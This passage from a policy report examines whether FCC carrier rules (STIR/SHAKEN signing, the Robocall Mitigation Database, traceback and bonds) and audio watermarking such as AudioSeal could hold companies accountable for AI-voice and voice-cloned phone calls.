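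The messages travel in the call's audio, so they can cross the non-IP links that remove STIR/SHAKEN signatures. But authentication takes 63 seconds on average, which gives a scammer time to frighten someone before the check finishes. Both people also need the software and must have exchanged a key before the call. Rabhi and colleagues chose not to rely on any outside authority, so their system cannot authenticate a stranger. Certificates like those in STIR/SHAKEN can, but only for people who trust the companies that issue them.

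Proof of whom an AI agent is calling for may matter more than proof that a human is speaking. If a clinic gave each patient a key at registration, its agent could show that it was calling for the clinic. The patient would then know whom to hold responsible for the call, whether a nurse or software was speaking.

### How far the carrier rules fit AI callers

The carrier rules are an attractive model because they let regulators act against companies when the caller is hard to find. But the rules depended on several features of the phone network, and AI calling shares only some of them.

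#### Licensed gatekeepers

Carriers listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database are the phone network's gatekeepers because other carriers may accept calls only from them, as the FCC (2026) restated in July. AI-voice calls must go through these carriers like any other call, so the carrier rules already apply to them.

Some companies that sell AI agents may need to register too. The FCC requires filings from resellers of internet phone service, even if they own no network. A vendor that bundles phone service with its AI agent may count as a reseller, while one that connects its agent to a customer's existing phone account may not. Registration would be much harder to enforce for voice cloning, because a scammer can run the software on a private computer and play the result over any phone line.

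A call between two users of an internet app may never enter the phone network. The company that runs the app decides who can have an account, which may give it more control than any single carrier has. But the FCC's database does not cover such calls, so the company can choose how strict to be.

#### A standard before the mandate

Engineers had published the core standards for signing calls about two years before the FCC required carriers to use them. The FCC could require a spoken AI announcement without waiting for a technical standard, but a label that phones and screening software can read needs one. In 2024 the agency was still asking what form that label should take.

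Engineers could perhaps add a label for AI callers to the signed token, as they did for the caller's name with Rich Call Data. But the carrier signs a call before anyone speaks, so it could only pass on what its customer had declared. An app company could introduce a label faster because it controls the software at both ends of the call. If calls passed between different apps, the companies would have to agree on a format.

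#### A signature that names a responsible company

A STIR/SHAKEN signature identifies the carrier that signed the call. An AI-voice call may also involve a second company that generated the voice and a third that runs the agent holding the conversation. The signatures on the New Hampshire calls contained nothing that identified Eleven Labs.

A watermark in the audio could identify the company that generated the voice. Rabhi and colleagues describe AudioSeal, an existing system that hides a 16-bit code in audio to help detect synthetic speech. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 codes, enough to give each voice company its own. But AudioSeal does not work in real time, and it was designed for one-second clips with twice the sampling rate of an ordinary phone call. A scammer could also choose software that adds no watermark, much as robocallers chose carriers that did not sign calls.

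The company that runs an internet calling app already knows which account placed a call. It could display a verified name without a carrier's signature, but the recipient would have to trust the company's own checks.

#### Traceback

Carriers can trace an AI-voice call the same way they trace a recorded one, because they follow billing and routing records rather than the sound. The trace leads to the caller, as it did with Kramer, but not to whoever made the voice. To identify that person, investigators need other evidence, such as emails or payment records.

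Tracing a call on an app could be simpler than tracing a phone call, because one company may hold all the records, while a phone traceback usually involves several companies. But the rule that gives carriers 24 hours to answer a traceback request does not generally apply to app companies. An investigator may need a subpoena, as early phone tracebacks did at every step, and the company may be abroad.

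#### Loss of access

When the FCC removes a carrier from the database, it removes the company "from participation in U.S. phone networks" (FCC, 2026). An AI-calling vendor that resells phone service could lose its business this way, but a voice-cloning company could not, because its customers can use its voices through any carrier willing to serve them.

The sanction works because carriers need one another to complete calls. An app can connect its own users without carriers, so the FCC cannot isolate it in the same way. The app company can close a scammer's account, but the scammer may be able to open another, just as some banned carriers have returned under new names.

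A financial guarantee could make that tactic more expensive. In its call-centre proposal, the FCC asked whether to use bonds or fees to make illegal calls from abroad unprofitable. An AI-calling vendor that had to post a bond before placing calls would lose the money if it broke the rules, and would have to post another bond to start again under a new name. The amount would be hard to set, because large fraud operations might treat a small bond as a business expense, while a large one could shut out honest start-ups, such as one selling appointment reminders to clinics.
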